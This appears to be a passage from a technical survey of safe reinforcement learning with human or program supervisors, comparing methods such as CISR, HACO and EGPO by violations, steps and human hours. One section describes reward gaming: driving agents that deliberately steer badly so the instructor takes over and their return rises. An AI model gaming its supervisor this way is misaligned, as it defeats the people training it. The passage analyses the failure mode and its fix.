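The 4.5 hours also depended on who was supervising. Two of the paper's authors did it, and they knew how the network would use their labels. Someone new to the project would need instructions and might make more mistakes. Long sessions make supervision harder for anyone. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) lists fatigue, delayed reactions and cost as limits on how long people can supervise robots.

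Saunders and colleagues also made the person's job easier by choosing violations that a player can avert at the last moment. In Pong, a paddle near the forbidden zone can move up. Losing a point would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. The person would have to understand the game well enough to spot that mistake, and would probably need more than 0.8 seconds per frame. Slowing the game also gave the person time to think, but it is rarely possible to slow a moving machine in this way.

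### Looking further ahead

*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) extended HIRL to handle violations that become unavoidable before they happen. Its method, MBHI, learns a model of the environment as well as a blocker. Before each action, MBHI simulates several steps of the agent's current policy and applies the blocker to the predicted states. If a violation looks likely, a planner chooses a different action.

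In one of their tasks, a puck must reach a target without entering a forbidden area. In each step, it can move at most 0.025 units and change its speed by at most 0.002. From full speed, it needs about $0.025^2/(2\cdot0.002)\approx0.16$ units to stop, which it would cover in just over six steps without braking. As with the car approaching a wall, a one-step check comes too late, but MBHI's ten-step prediction leaves enough room to stop.

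Xu and colleagues tested MBHI on five simulated tasks with five seeds each. They gave HIRL the same blocker, the same underlying learning algorithm and the same way of choosing safe actions. HIRL succeeded on a version of the puck task in which the puck can stop at once, but it failed on the other four tasks. MBHI avoided most violations on all five tasks and nearly all of them on the two puck tasks. MBHI also used different penalties and a bonus for exploration, so looking ahead was not the only difference. But HIRL's success when the puck could stop at once suggests that looking ahead mattered most.

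The human phase took about three hours for the puck tasks and a robot arm, and about five hours for a four-legged robot. Xu and colleagues estimate that each label took about 0.1 seconds, which implies roughly 108,000 labels in three hours and 180,000 in five. Labeling was quick because the person only had to mark contact with an obstacle, and the model then identified which earlier actions led to the contact.

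To collect enough examples, Xu and colleagues sometimes started the agent near the obstacle and hid the penalty for hitting it, so that the agent would not learn to stay away. Both changes lower $\rho$, but they also make collisions more likely. When a puck can no longer stop in time, labeling the collision does not prevent it. Xu and colleagues don't separately report the number of collisions that happened while they collected labels. They may therefore have saved some of the human time by allowing extra violations.

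### Paying people to explore safely

People can also provide safety information without watching the agent. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) paid 20 contractors to explore a simulated arena for eight hours each while avoiding its edges. A network learned to simulate the arena from recordings of this exploration. Contractors then spent another ten hours rating simulated clips, and the agent used the simulator and the ratings to plan its actions.

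In the arena with open edges, this approach led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than a standard learning algorithm, whose agent fell more than 900 times even in the best case. The standard agent collected all three apples in the arena, while the new agent collected two on average. The new approach took 170 person-hours, about 38 times as many as HIRL's human phase, although the tasks are too different to compare directly.

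All of the new method's violations during training were mistakes by the contractors. Rahtz and colleagues had made little effort to prevent these mistakes, and they suggest paying contractors to be more careful. They also repeated the training without the recordings that contained violations, and the final agent was about as safe. This result is more encouraging than those of the offline experiments in the previous section, but here people had also rated how dangerous the simulated situations looked.

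### Counting working time in recent robot experiments

Several experiments from 2026 measure human work in robot learning. Most aim to teach a task quickly, not to satisfy a limit on violations, but they show how much the choice of unit matters. The table compares the length of the recordings with the time people needed to make them.

| Experiment | Human work | Recorded time | Working time | Ratio |
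|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahtz and colleagues | Exploring the arena | About 46 hours | 160 hours | 3.5 |
| Zetta-RSR | Demonstrating household tasks | 24 hours | 64 hours | 2.7 |
| Mulligan | Supervising 200 attempts to route a cable | 1.7 hours | 5.2 hours | 3.0 |

The first recorded time is an estimate from about 10 million frames at 60 frames per second. The second row comes from *Zetta-RSR* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which counts preparation, resetting the scene and breaks as working time. The third describes the one session that *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) timed. In all three cases, counting only the recorded time would miss well over half of the work.

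Intervention time understates the human's work even more. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), one trained operator supervised every run without knowing which method was learning. The operator controlled 15–20% of steps early in training and 0–3% near the end. As in Pong, the agent needed less help as it improved, but the operator still had to watch the remaining steps.

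Some papers don't even report the total intervention time. Ankile and colleagues examined HiL-SERL and ConRFT, two systems in which a person corrects a robot as it learns. Both papers plot the share of steps under human control, but neither gives the number or total length of the interventions for any task.

*Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) reports takeover time and also uses total elapsed time to approximate the burden of supervision. Takeover time underestimates the supervisor's work because it excludes watching, while elapsed time may overestimate it because it includes computation that might not need anyone's attention. The actual work during training probably lies between the two, and preparation adds to it.

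One person can also supervise several robots. In the Zetta-RSR experiments, one operator watched four robots for 6 to 8.5 hours, depending on the method and the underlying model, while the robots collected 600 successful recordings. Zheng and colleagues counted all the time the operator spent watching, including periods without intervention, but did not log the time spent preparing and debugging the simulation.

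Sharing an operator saves time only if the robots rarely need help at the same time, and the saving depends on how the operator's attention is divided. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposed a measure called return on human effort for fleets that share operators. In simulations with 100 robots, its method of assigning people to robots scored up to 8.8 times higher on this measure than the alternatives.

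Newer systems also automate more of the supervisor's job than HIRL did. *UniIntervene* (2026) detects when a robot has stopped making progress and produces corrective actions itself. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), learns when to intervene, what to do and when to return control, but keeps a person ready to take over in an emergency. If that person must watch continuously, reducing the number of interventions does not reduce the hours they work. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) argues that a claim of autonomy should state which decisions a system now makes reliably and where human supervision has moved.

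Researchers can also fix the required reliability and measure how much human work each system needs to reach it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study that did this for two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A similar test of blocking methods could run for 20 million frames, allow one violation per million, and report the person-hours each method needs to stay within that limit. The early Road Runner blocker would have failed such a test, even though it looked safe for most of its run.

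## A teacher that learned from earlier students

In HIRL, a program learned from a person which actions to block, and the main burden was the person's working hours. A program can also learn to supervise by training other agents. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) introduced one such method, CISR. Its teacher is a program with several ways of rescuing an agent, called the student, from danger. The teacher trains one student after another and learns which kind of rescue to use at each stage of training. The main results cover students that trained after the teacher had finished learning, and these students had very few failures. The totals leave out the earlier students that the teacher learned from, 30 students in one experiment and 140 in the other.

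### How the rescues work

Turchetta and colleagues compare CISR to teaching a child to ride a bicycle. Training wheels, a parent who catches the child, and knee pads all prevent serious injuries, but training wheels eventually hold the child back, so someone has to decide when to switch from one form of protection to the next.

Each kind of rescue, or intervention, has a set of trigger states and a reset rule. When the student enters a trigger state, the teacher moves it to a safe state according to the rule, and the student earns no reward for that step. The student must eventually manage without the teacher, so it trains under limits of $\kappa_i$ expected failures and $\tau_i$ expected visits to trigger states per episode. Students learn to meet both limits with a Lagrangian version of PPO.

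Turchetta and colleagues prove two results about these interventions. One concerns the student after training. If the task allows $\kappa$ expected failures per episode and

$$\tau_i+\kappa_i\le\kappa,$$

then any policy that meets both limits with the teacher also meets the task's limit without it. Up to the first rescue, an episode unfolds in the same way whether or not there is a teacher. Without one, the student therefore enters a trigger state in at most a fraction $\tau_i$ of episodes. Even if it fails every time, this adds at most $\tau_i$ failures per episode, because a failure ends the episode. Failures that involve no trigger state add at most $\kappa_i$. Some interventions in the experiments use $\tau_i=0.1$, so even with $\kappa_i=0$ the result allows a failure in one of every ten unprotected episodes.

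The other result is that the student never fails during training if the trigger states include every unsafe state and no single step leads from outside the trigger states to an unsafe one. Under these conditions, the teacher always rescues the student in time. As with safety filters, the guarantee of zero violations depends on the assumptions, and someone has to know the task well enough to choose the trigger states.

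### How the teacher learns

The teacher starts with one intervention. It switches to the next when the student's average return is above one threshold and its rate of constraint violations is below another. With up to $K$ switches, the teacher has to choose $K+1$ interventions and $2K$ thresholds, or $3K+1$ settings in total. It searches for good settings as follows:

1. Choose a value for every setting.
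2. Train a new student from scratch under the resulting curriculum.
3. Let the finished student perform the task without protection, and use its average return as the curriculum's score.
4. Choose new settings based on all the scores so far, and repeat.

The last step uses Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scores and then tries settings whose predicted scores are good or still uncertain.

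Scoring a finished student can cause failures, because the student isn't necessarily safe. Turchetta and colleagues therefore describe a version in which the teacher keeps one of its interventions active while scoring students. In their experiments, however, they scored finished students without any intervention.

### Results for the later students

In Frozen Lake, the student must cross a grid of 100 squares to reach a goal without stepping into a lake. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and sideways otherwise. Two soft resets, which trigger one or two squares from a lake, move the student back one step. A hard reset triggers one square from a lake and sends the student back to the start.

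In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft must land on a flat pad surrounded by rugged ground that changes in every episode. The craft can't sense its height above the ground, so it can land safely only on the pad. Two interventions, Narrow and Wide, keep it inside a funnel above the pad. A craft 0.05 units beyond the edge of the pad triggers Narrow below a height of 1, but Wide only below 0.025. Over the pad, too much speed or tilt triggers a rescue. The teacher then stops the craft, sets it upright and moves it to a safer position.

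The table shows averages for 10 later students per curriculum. Turchetta and colleagues repeated the whole procedure, including the teacher's training, with three random seeds.

| Environment | Supervision during training | Success after training | Final return | Failures in training, per student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Learned curriculum | 96.0% | 5.37 | 0 |
| Frozen Lake | Soft reset, one square | 85.0% | 4.84 | 0 |
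| Frozen Lake | Soft reset, two squares | 82.7% | 4.67 | 0 |
| Frozen Lake | Hard reset | 0.0% | −0.22 | 0 |
| Frozen Lake | None | 76.8% | 4.33 | 3,076 |
| Lunar Lander | Learned curriculum | 89.2% | 236 | 1.7 |
| Lunar Lander | Narrow | 72.7% | 187 | 0.9 |
| Lunar Lander | Wide | 79.2% | 200 | 3.5 |
| Lunar Lander | None | 88.5% | 225 | 1,251 |

In Frozen Lake, students with only the hard reset never explored far enough to find the goal. Soft resets let students find it, but also let them recover from mistakes that would end a real episode. The learned curriculum starts with a soft reset and later switches to the hard one. In Lunar Lander, it starts with Narrow and then switches to Wide. Students learn quickly under Narrow but see little of the environment.

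The success rate after the learned curriculum varied by only about 0.4 percentage points between seeds in both environments. This figure includes the variation between trained teachers, whereas Tetteh and Fleming did an exact rerun with the same seeds.

The learned curriculum kept Lunar Lander students relatively safe during training but did not make them safer afterward. They crashed or flew off the map in 9.9% of unprotected episodes, compared with 9.2% for students that never had a teacher. At a 9.9% failure rate, they would fail about 99 times in 1,000 episodes, compared with 1.7 times during all of training.

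### Counting the earlier students

The paper's appendix describes how the teacher trained, which is enough to work out the number of earlier students and steps.

| | Frozen Lake | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| Curricula tried | 10 random, then 20 chosen by the search | 4 fixed, then 10 chosen by the search |
| Students per curriculum | 1 | 10 |
| Earlier students | 30 | 140 |
| Steps per student | 110,000 | 1.5 million |
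| Steps by earlier students | 3.3 million | 210 million |
| Estimated failures during their training | 0 | 126 to 490 |

Turchetta and colleagues don't report the earlier students' failures, so the last row estimates them from the results for fixed interventions. In Frozen Lake, none of these interventions led to a failure. Every Lunar Lander curriculum is built from Narrow and Wide, which led to 0.9 and 3.5 failures per student. For 140 students, that makes 126 and 490 failures, and the true total is probably between them.

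Scoring the finished students adds more. If $N$ students each perform $n$ unprotected episodes and a fraction $p$ of these end in failure, the total number of failures is

$$F(n)=F_{\text{train}}+N\,n\,p .$$

Turchetta and colleagues don't state $n$ for the teacher's search, so any value is an assumption. The fraction $p$ is easier to estimate, because finished Lunar Lander students failed in 9.9% of episodes after the learned curriculum and 23.8% after Narrow alone, with Wide in between. At those rates, each scoring episode per student adds about 14 to 33 failures across the 140 students. Scoring would cause about 140 to 330 failures with 10 episodes per student, roughly as many as training did, and about 1,400 to 3,300 with 100.

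In the final tests, students flew for 200,000 steps, or about 1,000 landings of 200 steps each. If the teacher's search used equally long tests, scoring the students would cause 14,000 to 33,000 failures. Keeping an intervention active during scoring would avoid most of them. The scores would then underestimate how well a student can do on its own, but the teacher only needs them to rank curricula.

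### When the teacher pays for itself

Spreading a one-off cost over later uses is called amortization. If training the teacher costs $C$ and each later student costs $c$, then with $m$ later students the cost per student is

$$c+\frac{C}{m}.$$

The table applies this to Lunar Lander. The step counts leave out the scoring episodes.

| Later students | Failures per student, without scoring | Failures per student, with 100 scoring episodes | Steps per student |
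|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 to 492 | 1,514 to 3,824 | 211.5 million |
| 10 | 14 to 51 | 153 to 384 | 22.5 million |
| 100 | 3 to 7 | 17 to 40 | 3.6 million |
| Any number, no teacher | 1,251 | 1,251 | 1.5 million |

Each later student has about 1,249 fewer failures than a student without a teacher. If scoring caused no failures, the first later student would be enough to offset the failures from training the teacher. With 100 scoring episodes it would take two to four students, and with 1,000 it would take 12 to 28. In Frozen Lake, even if all 30 earlier students failed in each of 100 scoring episodes, the total would be 3,000, slightly less than the failures of a single student without a teacher. The reported safety advantage therefore remains when the uncounted failures are included, as long as the teacher is used for more than a few later students.

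The teacher may never save as many steps as its own training took. Earlier students used 3.3 million steps in Frozen Lake and 210 million in Lunar Lander, and the reported experiments show no saving to offset them, because students trained for equally long with and without a teacher. If the curriculum let later students reach the same level in half the steps, the savings would equal the earlier steps after 60 students in Frozen Lake and 280 in Lunar Lander. Even if later students needed no training at all, it would take 30 and 140 students, respectively.

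The curriculum plausibly saves steps in Frozen Lake, where it led to much higher success after equal training. A student without a teacher might need far more than 110,000 steps to reach 96% success, if it ever did. A comparison that counted all steps equally would train one such student for 3.41 million steps and compare it with a single later student of the teacher. In Lunar Lander, students with and without a teacher ended with similar returns, so there is little reason to expect a saving.

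The teacher thus makes training safer but adds steps. This is worthwhile on a machine where a crash is much worse than an extra hour of supervised practice, provided the rescues work there, but it makes little sense in a simulator.

### What the search adds to the rescues

The designers supplied the interventions, which prevent failures without any data from earlier students. Comparing the learned curriculum with no supervision therefore credits the teacher's search with preventing failures that the interventions prevent on their own. In Frozen Lake, students had no training failures under any fixed intervention. In Lunar Lander, students had fewer training failures with Narrow alone (0.9) than with the learned curriculum (1.7).

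The learned curriculum reduced the finished students' unprotected failure rate from 23.8% with Narrow alone to 9.9%, or 139 fewer failures per 1,000 landings. At that rate, it would take about 900 to 3,500 landings to offset the failures in the earlier students' training. If the teacher also used 100 scoring episodes per student, it would take 11,000 to 27,500 landings. One later student could make all of these landings, so offsetting the earlier failures depends on how much the finished policies are used and hardly at all on how many students there are.

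A designer could also skip the search and write a curriculum by hand, for example Narrow for the first half of training and Wide for the second. If this did nearly as well as the learned curriculum, most of the 210 million steps would have been unnecessary. The published results don't compare the two.

### What the reviewers objected to

Some of these problems came up before publication, in reviews by four anonymous reviewers for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, published as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (2020). One reviewer observed that the evaluation leaves out the first 30 to 100 learners, which partly hides how many agents must train before a good curriculum exists. The published appendix implies an even larger number for Lunar Lander. Another reviewer wanted the paper to discuss how the first few students have worse experiences than later ones, which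 might raise ethical questions in real use.

Turchetta and colleagues respond to the concern about how much training the search requires by arguing that it needs few rounds. In Lunar Lander, the search tried only 14 curricula, but testing them took 140 students, which is less clearly a small number. They also show that a curriculum can transfer to other kinds of students. They reused the curriculum found for students with accurate sensors and two-layer networks, unchanged, on students with noisy sensors and on students with smaller, one-layer networks.

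| Lunar Lander students | Success, learned curriculum | Success, no teacher | Training failures, learned curriculum | Training failures, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.2% | 88.5% | 1.7 | 1,251 |
| Noisy sensors | 83.4% | 86.0% | 2.6 | 1,696 |
| One-layer network | 92.1% | 94.5% | 1.9 | 1,175 |

Transfer matters because finished policies are easy to copy. A company with 1,000 identical robots needs only one good student, which the teacher's search may already have produced. Training more students is useful only if something has changed, such as the sensors or the network, and the table shows that the curriculum can still work after such changes. One reviewer complained that the paper gave no convincing reason for training many students. Turchetta and colleagues suggest using a curriculum on robots with different sensors, or finding one in a simulator and applying it to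 physical machines.

All three groups of students performed the same task with the same interventions, though. A different task would need new trigger states and resets, and perhaps a new search. In the test with noisy sensors, the teacher still used exact positions to decide when to rescue the student. This is realistic in a laboratory with motion-capture cameras, but a student without a teacher doesn't get that help.

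The reviewer who pointed out the missing learners also suspected that a simple heuristic might do just as well, since the curricula switch at most once or twice. The reviewer suggested switching at regular intervals as a baseline. In response, the researchers added a comparison with an earlier curriculum method, which starts learning from scratch with each student. In Frozen Lake, its students reached 57.4% success. The reviewer welcomed this comparison but noted that it doesn't show whether a large share of the possible curricula would perform well. Lunar Lander has only four possible sequences of interventions, so testing each with a few fixed switching times would answer much of the question.

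One reviewer also doubted that anyone could design resets that always save the student without detailed knowledge of the task, and described many of them as teleporting the agent to safety. According to the paper, the teacher does not need to know how the environment works or how to perform the task, but designing these interventions may require approximate, local knowledge of the dynamics. The paper cites systems that prevent aircraft from stalling as evidence that very reliable rescues exist.

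Both statements can be true, because the search program doesn't need this knowledge if a person has already built it into the resets. In Lunar Lander, that person knew where the pad was, that it was flat, and which speeds and tilts were dangerous near the ground. A comparison that lists only "no model required" therefore omits the most valuable help CISR receives. The result tables also don't show how often the teacher stepped in. If the earlier Frozen Lake students needed one rescue per 100 steps, the teacher performed 33,000 rescues before the reported students began. With a physical robot, a person might have to pick it up each time.

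According to NeurIPS's summary of the discussion, all four reviewers supported acceptance in the end, and all had at least minor concerns.

### Curricula without earlier students

A curriculum can also take shape while a single agent trains. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, presented a method called Simmer, which starts with a strict cost limit and gradually relaxes it. The agent also receives its remaining cost budget as part of the state. Without discounting, this budget starts at $z_0=d$ and changes by

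$$z_{t+1}=z_t-c_t .$$

If the limit is 25 and a shortcut through a danger zone uses up 10, the agent can take the shortcut and stay within the limit after using 5 but not after using 20. An agent that sees only its position can't tell these situations apart.

In one version of Simmer, a feedback controller adjusts a planned schedule of limits according to recent costs. In another, a small learning program decides when to raise or lower the limit. Sootla and colleagues say the major difference from CISR is that Simmer involves no pretraining. They prefer Simmer for a new task about which little is known, and CISR when a rule for choosing constraints can transfer from another task.

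Simmer has no resets, and Sootla and colleagues say an initial burst of violations is inevitable. On six Safety Gym tasks, they raised the limit from 10 to 25 in steps of 5 and compared Simmer with the damped Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues. Simmer's cost rate during training was 22% to 30% lower, with similar final returns on most tasks.

Most of this reduction follows from the schedule. An agent that spent equal time at limits of 10, 15, 20 and 25 and met each exactly would have an average cost of 17.5 per episode of 1,000 steps, or a cost rate of 0.0175. Simmer's cost rate was between 0.0177 and 0.0183 on five of the six tasks. The more interesting finding is that the strict early limits usually reduced final return only slightly.

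Each stage lasted about 10.6 million steps, so the limit reached 25 only after roughly 32 million. That is more than three times as long as the whole training run of a simple robot in the original Safety Gym comparison. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that the method improves safety but reduces sample efficiency, because it effectively learns a series of safe policies.

Simmer's tuning runs are roughly comparable to CISR's earlier students. Sootla and colleagues tried four values for one setting of the underlying Lagrangian controller and six for another, and reported their best results. Turchetta and colleagues describe their curriculum policy as a kind of hyperparameter, or training setting. On that view, the 140 Lunar Lander students are CISR's tuning budget, and a fair comparison would count Simmer's trial runs in the same way. CISR's budget is unusually easy to reconstruct because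 an algorithm did the tuning and the paper describes each round.

Other methods make the training tasks safer instead of changing the limit. *Prioritizing safety via curriculum learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2024) proposed Safe Curriculum Generation (SCG), which moves from easier tasks to the target tasks as the agent improves. For a car, an easy task might be driving on an empty road. SCG begins with tasks in which the agent incurs little cost, then favors those in which it also earns high reward, and finally approaches the target tasks while still requiring low cost and high reward.

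The order matters because an ordinary curriculum can lead an agent into danger. In one experiment, an agent in a maze had to reach a goal on the far side of a hazardous area. A curriculum method that ignored cost moved the goal gradually toward its final position, so the goal was inside the hazardous area early in training. The agent then had to either enter the area or fail the task.

To measure safety during training, Koprulu and colleagues counted only expected cost above the limit, as CRAX does, and summed it over the tasks the curriculum chose. In the maze, with ten seeds, SCG had the lowest total of nine methods, including five established curriculum methods and one that trained on the target tasks from the start. SCG needs neither resets nor earlier students, and the reported violations come from the same run in which it develops its curriculum. However, someone must be able to create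 easier versions of the task, for example by moving the goal. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) also generates and orders training scenarios, in its case to improve a probabilistic guarantee of safety.

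## A driver who takes over: totals, rates and attention

A curriculum can make training tasks safer, but the agent still has to learn them by trial and error. A driving instructor with a second set of controls prevents accidents and shows the learner what to do. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea in a method called EGPO, with a trained program as the instructor in most experiments. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) presents HACO, in which the instructor is a person. A standard Lagrangian method had 61 times as many training violations as HACO in total, but less than twice as many per step.

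### Learning from takeovers

Li and colleagues used MetaDrive, the driving simulator from the CLIP experiments. The car has to reach a destination without hitting other vehicles, traffic cones or warning triangles, and each collision counts as a violation. The agent trains on 50 road scenes and is tested on 50 others. During training, a person sits at a steering wheel and watches every step. When they see danger, they press a paddle, drive the car out of trouble and hand back control.

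HACO's agent receives neither reward nor cost from the simulator. It learns instead from two actions at each takeover step: $a_n$, which the agent proposed, and $a_h$, which the person carried out. Training adjusts a value function $Q$ to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a_n)-Q(s,a_h)\big],$$

so the person's actions gain value and the rejected ones lose it. A second update passes these values back to earlier steps, as in ordinary reinforcement learning but without a reward. This lets the agent learn from the stretches it drove by itself as well. The policy then maximizes

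$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)+\mathcal{H}(\pi)-Q^{\text{int}}(s,a)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ favors varied actions and $Q^{\text{int}}$ predicts future penalties for causing takeovers.

### Why the agent leans on its supervisor

Without the last term, the agent learns to make the instructor take over. This is easiest to see in EGPO, whose agent does receive a reward. Suppose an unskilled agent would earn 100 points by driving alone, while the instructor would earn 350. If the agent steers toward the edge of the road at once, the instructor takes over and the return for the episode is nearly 350. Driving worse therefore raises the agent's return, because the instructor handles more of the episode.

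The problem remains even without a reward. HACO's values describe what happens when the agent and the person drive together, so a move that triggers a takeover leads to a stretch of highly valued driving. When Li and colleagues left out the penalty, the agent drove straight toward the road boundary. Its success rate was zero in the tests, where nobody takes over. Peng and colleagues got the same result with EGPO.

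EGPO treats each step under the instructor's control as a cost and uses a Lagrangian method to keep the expected total below 20 per episode. HACO uses a fixed formula instead:

$$C(s,a_n)=1-\frac{a_n\cdot a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}.$$

An action consists of a steering value and an acceleration value. If the agent accelerates while the person brakes, with neither steering, the two actions point in opposite directions and the penalty is 2. If both brake but the person brakes harder, the penalty is 0. The agent is penalized only at the first step of a takeover, because that step made the person react.

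The formula allows for slow human reactions. A person often takes over a moment late, when the agent may already be correcting its mistake, and a constant penalty would punish that correction. With a constant penalty of 1, the agent learned to stay at the starting point, where it never caused a takeover.

### Totals and rates

The table compares HACO with the methods that had no driver. The fourth column is the third divided by the second.

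| Method | Training steps | Training violations | Violations per 1,000 steps | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1 million | 1,840 | 1.8 | 0.73 |
| SAC with a collision penalty | 1 million | 2,760 | 2.8 | 0.82 |
| CPO | 1 million | 4,360 | 4.4 | 0.21 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1 million | 11,640 | 11.6 | 0.51 |
| PPO with a collision penalty | 1 million | 24,340 | 24.3 | 0.69 |

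SAC-Lagrangian had 61 times as many violations as HACO in total, because it trained for 33 times as many steps and had 1.8 times as many violations per step. HACO's short run is an advantage, because its agent could already drive by the end of it, but the violation rate per step doesn't measure this.

The total has a different weakness because it depends on when the researchers stop training the baseline. Suppose SAC-Lagrangian trained for another million steps at 0.5 violations per 1,000 steps. Its total would rise to 2,340, or 78 times HACO's, while its rate would fall to 1.17, almost the same as HACO's.

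A low rate can also come from an agent that has learned almost nothing. HG-DAgger, an older method in the same comparison, has the agent copy the person's actions during takeovers. It had 38 violations in 50,000 steps, a rate of 0.8 per 1,000, but its finished agent succeeded in only 4% of test episodes. The 50,000 steps include 30,000 of demonstrations recorded before the agent started driving. If all 38 violations came afterward, the rate over the remaining 20,000 steps was 1.9 per 1,000.

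In another experiment, total collisions and collisions per step rank the same two methods in opposite orders. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) introduced PVP, a successor to HACO that sets the value of the person's action to +1 and that of the rejected action to −1. With a person at a keyboard, PVP had 77 collisions in 40,000 steps, or 1.9 per 1,000. SAC-Lagrangian had a slightly lower rate, 1.8 per 1,000, but 24 times as many collisions in total. PVP's agent also drove better, with a success rate of 0.86 against 0.73.

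### Violations before a fixed success rate

Someone who wants a competent driving agent needs to know how much harm it takes to produce one. Let $S(t)$ be the agent's success rate in tests after $t$ training steps, and let $q$ be the required rate. The relevant count is

$$V_q=\sum_{t<T_q}c_t,\qquad T_q=\min\{t:S(t)\ge q\}.$$

Extra training after the agent reaches the required level no longer changes the result, and an agent that never learns to drive cannot score well. Researchers could also measure the person's time up to $T_q$. Since a lucky test could end the count early, they should require the agent to pass several tests in a row.

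Li and colleagues don't report this measure, but their table contains a close match. SAC with a collision penalty reached a success rate of 0.82, nearly the same as HACO's, with 92 times as many violations. It may have reached that level well before the end of its run, so 92 is probably too high. But at its average rate, it would have had about 28 violations in its first 10,000 steps, before its settings allow learning to start. Unless collisions were much rarer early in the run, it could not have learned to drive with only 30 violations. SAC-Lagrangian's success rate averaged 0.73, so for $q=0.83$ a fair table might have to list it as not reaching the target.

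A small experiment with EGPO comes closer still. A person supervised the agent on a single map.

| Method | Steps | Training violations | Violations per 1,000 steps | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO with a person | 15,000 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 185,000 | 453 | 2.4 | 0.94 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 200,000 | 285 | 1.4 | 0.60 |

Peng and colleagues say SAC-Lagrangian needed 185,000 steps to get similar results, so the totals here are close to $V_q$. SAC-Lagrangian had 74 times as many violations as EGPO in total and six times as many per step. The difference in totals is the better comparison, although one person on one map is weak evidence for its exact size.

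Li and colleagues also trained HACO in CARLA, another driving simulator. HACO and PPO both reached a success rate of 0.35, HACO after 8,000 steps and PPO after 500,000. These equal success rates would be ideal for comparing violations in training, but the results include only violations in tests.

Testing the agent without the driver also causes violations, as CISR's scoring episodes do. The finished HACO agent averaged 0.79 violations per test episode, so 38 test episodes cause as many violations as all of its training. SAC-Lagrangian's finished agent averaged 0.72, so although HACO made training much safer, it did not produce a safer agent.

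### Takeover steps and watched steps

HACO's driver was in control for about 8,316 of the 30,000 training steps, or 28%. Training took about 50 minutes, so the driver was in control for roughly 14 minutes and watched for the other 36. The watching also counts as work, as in the labor formula for blocking, but here it lasts until training ends.

A takeover count is still useful because it shows how much of the driving the agent handled and how many examples it learned from. In HACO, the share of steps under human control fell during training. But a table that lists only takeover steps would understate the human time HACO required by a factor of more than three.

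The choice between the two counts can also change which method appears to need less supervision. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) presented AIM in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*. An AIM agent learns to predict when an expert would step in and asks for help at those moments, so the expert does not have to watch the rest of the time. Cai and colleagues gave each method a budget of 2,000 steps that require the expert's attention.

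| Method | Takeover steps | Watched steps | All training steps | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 400 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.62 |
| HG-DAgger | 900 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.61 |
| AIM | 1,900 | 1,900 | 7,700 | 0.82 |

AIM needed almost five times as many takeover steps as PVP, but the two needed about the same number of watched steps, and AIM's agent drove much better than PVP's. PVP takes less effort if the expert has to be present anyway, but AIM makes better use of the expert's time if the expert can do other work between requests.

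AIM's agent drove about 5,800 steps with nobody watching, so its safety depended on asking for help in time. The main results don't include violations during training, which this arrangement might increase. The expert was a program, trained with PPO-Lagrangian for 20 million steps, so it could take control instantly. A person called back from other work would first have to understand the traffic.

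A later robot system, *Reward-DAgger* (2026), also reduces how much a person has to watch. It uses a model that estimates a robot's progress on its task to decide when to call a person. In simulation, it had the highest return on human effort, the measure Fleet-DAgger introduced for operators shared among robots.

### How good the attention is

Two people can watch the same number of steps and prevent very different numbers of collisions. The PVP paper proves a bound that separates the causes. Let $\kappa$ be the share of steps on which the agent does something undesirable and the person fails to step in. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that the person's own action is undesirable, and $\psi$ the share of steps under the person's control. The expected share of steps with an undesirable action is then at most

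$$\kappa+\epsilon\psi .$$

Suppose a driver controls the car for 30% of steps, makes a mistake on one in 1,000 of those steps, and overlooks a dangerous move on one in 2,000 of all steps. The bound on the rate of undesirable actions is $0.0005+0.001\cdot0.3=0.0008$ per step, or 24 in 30,000 steps. If the driver gets tired and overlooks twice as many dangerous moves, the bound rises to 39, even though the numbers of takeover steps and watched steps stay the same.

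The equipment matters too. The PVP experiments repeated HACO with three control devices, for 40,000 steps each.

| Device | HACO: collisions | HACO: takeover steps | HACO: success | PVP: collisions | PVP: takeover steps | PVP: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | 42 | 21,200 | 0.36 | 12 | 10,300 | 0.81 |
| Gamepad | 55 | 28,400 | 0.00 | 21 | 7,400 | 0.92 |
| Keyboard | 130 | 19,200 | 0.14 | 76 | 14,600 | 0.86 |

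With either method, there were at least three times as many collisions when the person used a keyboard as when they used a wheel. With a keyboard, HACO had 3.3 collisions per 1,000 steps, more than SAC-Lagrangian's 1.8. A person driving alone with a keyboard had 39 collisions in 30,000 steps, or 1.3 per 1,000, so some of the collisions under supervision may have happened because it is hard to steer with arrow keys.

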